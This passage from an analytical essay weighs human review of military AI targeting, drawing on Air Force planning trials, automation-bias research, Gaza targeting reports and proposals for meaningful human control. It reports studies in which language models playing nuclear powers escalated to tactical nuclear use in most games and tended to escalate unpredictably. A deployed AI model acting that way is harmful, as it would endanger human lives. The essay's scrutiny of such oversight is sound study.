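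Ramos concludes that people should keep control of lethal decisions in close ground combat, because machines compute but do not judge. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, since he had judgment, experience and elite troops and still made the wrong decision. The information he lacked was the position of his own men, which a cheap tracking beacon might have supplied. He concedes that AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

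Ramos's account doesn't establish either conclusion. A machine with only the same three reports would probably have fired too. A machine that also had the Rangers' positions would have had an advantage, but Ramos could have used that information equally well. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, so he is defending the weak version of the argument. He also writes that he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. That may be a good reason to want a person in charge, but it doesn't show whether people make fewer mistakes.

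### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025, the US Air Force compared software with people in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In one trial, teams from industry and the Air Force built software to match aircraft and weapons to military problems, and human battle managers worked on the same kind of task. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025 that the people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that not all of the software's plans were workable, because some, for example, relied on sensors unsuited to the weather.

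That is a small example of step 4, since the software had left out something that mattered and people noticed. But the Air Force later published figures that favoured the machines. It rated 97 per cent of the best software's plans as viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made, which typically took them about 19 minutes.

Comparing the best software with people in general favours the software. If seven programs each had a true success rate of 80 per cent and each attempted 20 problems, the chance that at least one would score 90 per cent or more by luck would be about 80 per cent. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48.

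A more important limitation is that the task of matching weapons to targets begins after someone has decided what to attack. A plan to bomb a building can be tactically excellent even if the building is a school. The trials are therefore good evidence that software can weigh aircraft, fuel and distances faster than a tired staff, and perhaps better, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would notice a reason not to attack.

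### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in crises where the main decision is whether to escalate. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model chose to surrender or fully give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

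These results are alarming, but Payne's games had no human players to compare with the models. Real leaders, who know that actual cities are at stake, have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. People who play war games sometimes do use them, and a model may also respond to the exercise as a game. Payne's simulated leaders had no allies to consult, no generals who might refuse an order and no frightened public. His study does show that one change in the scenario can reverse a model's behaviour, which would make it hard to certify such a model for crises that nobody has simulated.

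In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI's models simulate teams facing the same crisis. The models and the experts agreed on much of the broad strategy but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries, and all five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

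None of these simulations required the players to discover facts for themselves. The researchers decided what was relevant when they wrote the description of the crisis that they gave to the model. A player in Petrov's position would be told the number of missiles, but the researchers would test whether he thought to doubt the satellite only if they had made its report false.

### What a human reviewer adds

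Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that having a person check a machine, on the grounds that the two make different mistakes, can create a false sense of security. A person's involvement sometimes makes things worse. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

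The best-known problem with human checking is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of events. Students with an aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag. They also followed the aid's wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong.

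The aid could still have improved the students' overall performance. If they acted correctly on everything it flagged, and it missed a share f of events, their overall success rate would be 1 − 0.41f, which is higher than 97 per cent as long as the aid misses fewer than about 7 events in 100. So an aid can improve the average while making people less alert to the events it misses, which are the cases for which a military would want a person present.

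Heller reports that people remain prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, even when they are experts in the task, work in a team or have been warned that the machine may be wrong. Warnings can even make people trust the machine too little. He cites one explanation of the Vincennes disaster in which the crew trusted Aegis too little, whereas in the Patriot shootings of 2003 the crews trusted their system too much. Familiarity with AI may help more. In a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked people to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those with more experience were better at judging when to rely on it. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and military crews facing real aircraft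 may behave differently.

Even a fully alert reviewer can fail if she has no new information. *Who Holds the Reins?*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that oversight may be an illusion when the person relies on the same inputs as the machine. Petrov's case shows that this is slightly too strong, since he had only the machine's report but judged it using his own understanding of nuclear strategy. Still, such general knowledge can only make a reviewer suspicious, because it can't tell her what a particular building contains today.

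In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. In 15 of those, the software lacked a fact about the target. In the other 5, it had the facts but assessed them incorrectly. A reviewer who sees only the information the software had, and whose general knowledge does not help with the missing facts, can catch at most 5 mistakes. If she notices 60 per cent of those, she will catch 3. If she also has a separate source that contains the missing fact in 8 of the 15 cases, she could catch up to 13. She may also block some justified attacks, so her value also depends on how often she does that.

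Reports from recent wars describe much weaker checks. Bo cites an account by the Israeli magazine +972 of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it can't reveal that a man is a civilian. Schwarz and Renic cite a figure of 80 approvals in an hour, or 45 seconds each, for targets nominated by an American system.

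### Options that never appear

A reviewer who checks a recommended target may never learn what else the software considered. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes this problem in *The Triage Trap* (January 2026). In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the others, so the commander can only approve or reject what is left.

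The difference affects the remedy. Training a commander to be sceptical may help her assess the three targets on her screen, but she will not learn from it that a fourth existed, or that the analysts could have waited for another satellite pass. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty.

He gives an example from an exercise in which he helped play the enemy. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for members of the other team. One of them left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down, and the system ranked that camera's video below others with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the recording and recognised him by the uneven way he carried his weight. The analyst succeeded because he had a second source, access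 to the raw video and enough time to watch it. He could not have identified the man this way if the system had deleted the video it ranked low.

Talbert offers this as an illustration and does not measure how common the problem is. Human staffs also discard options before a commander sees them, usually without recording everything they rejected. Software could do better, since it can easily store every discarded option, and in the Air Force trial it produced more plans than people did. But software that produces ten plans for attacking a building will not include the option of leaving it alone unless someone has asked for that.

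Talbert also proposes changes to how people review recommendations. The person who finds a target should not be the one who approves the attack. The software should hide its confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgment, and it should be as easy to question a target as to approve it. Before an attack, the person in charge should explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. He admits that these steps take time and staff, and that people under pressure may follow them mechanically. For example, a commander could technically meet the requirement to explain each attack by typing "confirmed military site" 80 times an hour.

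### Information, time and authority

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, set three conditions for human control. A person should have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Heller thinks people will not meet these conditions, especially when weapons are fast or attack in swarms. He prefers what Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) calls "meaningful human certification", in which people use the time before a battle, when they can still think slowly, to approve the type of target and establish that the weapon can do the job.

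Certification is a good way to apply human judgment to anything people can know beforehand. It can't account for a bus that arrives after launch, and planners can be hurried too, as they were before the strike on Minab. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) similarly recommends that American policy stop focusing on what an operator can do after activation and define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement. Under either approach, a last-minute reviewer is worth having only if she can learn something that people missed at the earlier stages.

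No one has full awareness of the target area, and a commander does not need it. She does need at least one source of information that the software did not use, preferably one likely to contain what the software lacks. For a building, that might be a recent image, a public map or a call to someone who knows the neighbourhood. She also needs to see where each of the software's inputs came from and how old it is, which commanders could not see for the report about the Chinese ship.

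She needs as long as it takes to consult that source. If a new image takes four minutes to arrive, a 90-second review can't include it. For fixed targets, this is mostly a question of staffing. Checking 1,000 buildings for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. That is a small staff for a military that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. More reviewers wouldn't help against a missile 40 seconds away, so people have to make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose where and how the defence may fire automatically.

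Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to stop an attack. If she runs out of time, the attack should not go ahead by default unless waiting would endanger more people than firing. She must also be able to use her authority without damaging her career. Petrov had to break protocol to do what people now praise him for, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly.

Armies could test whether their reviewers meet these conditions. Airport security services project false images of weapons onto X-ray screens to check whether staff notice them. In exercises, armies could similarly mix 100 recommendations they know to be wrong with a larger number of sound ones, and count how many of each the reviewers stop. If the reviewers stop 70 of the bad ones and few of the good ones, step 5 is true for that kind of target and that way of working. If they stop only 5 of the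 bad ones, their review adds very little beyond formal approval.
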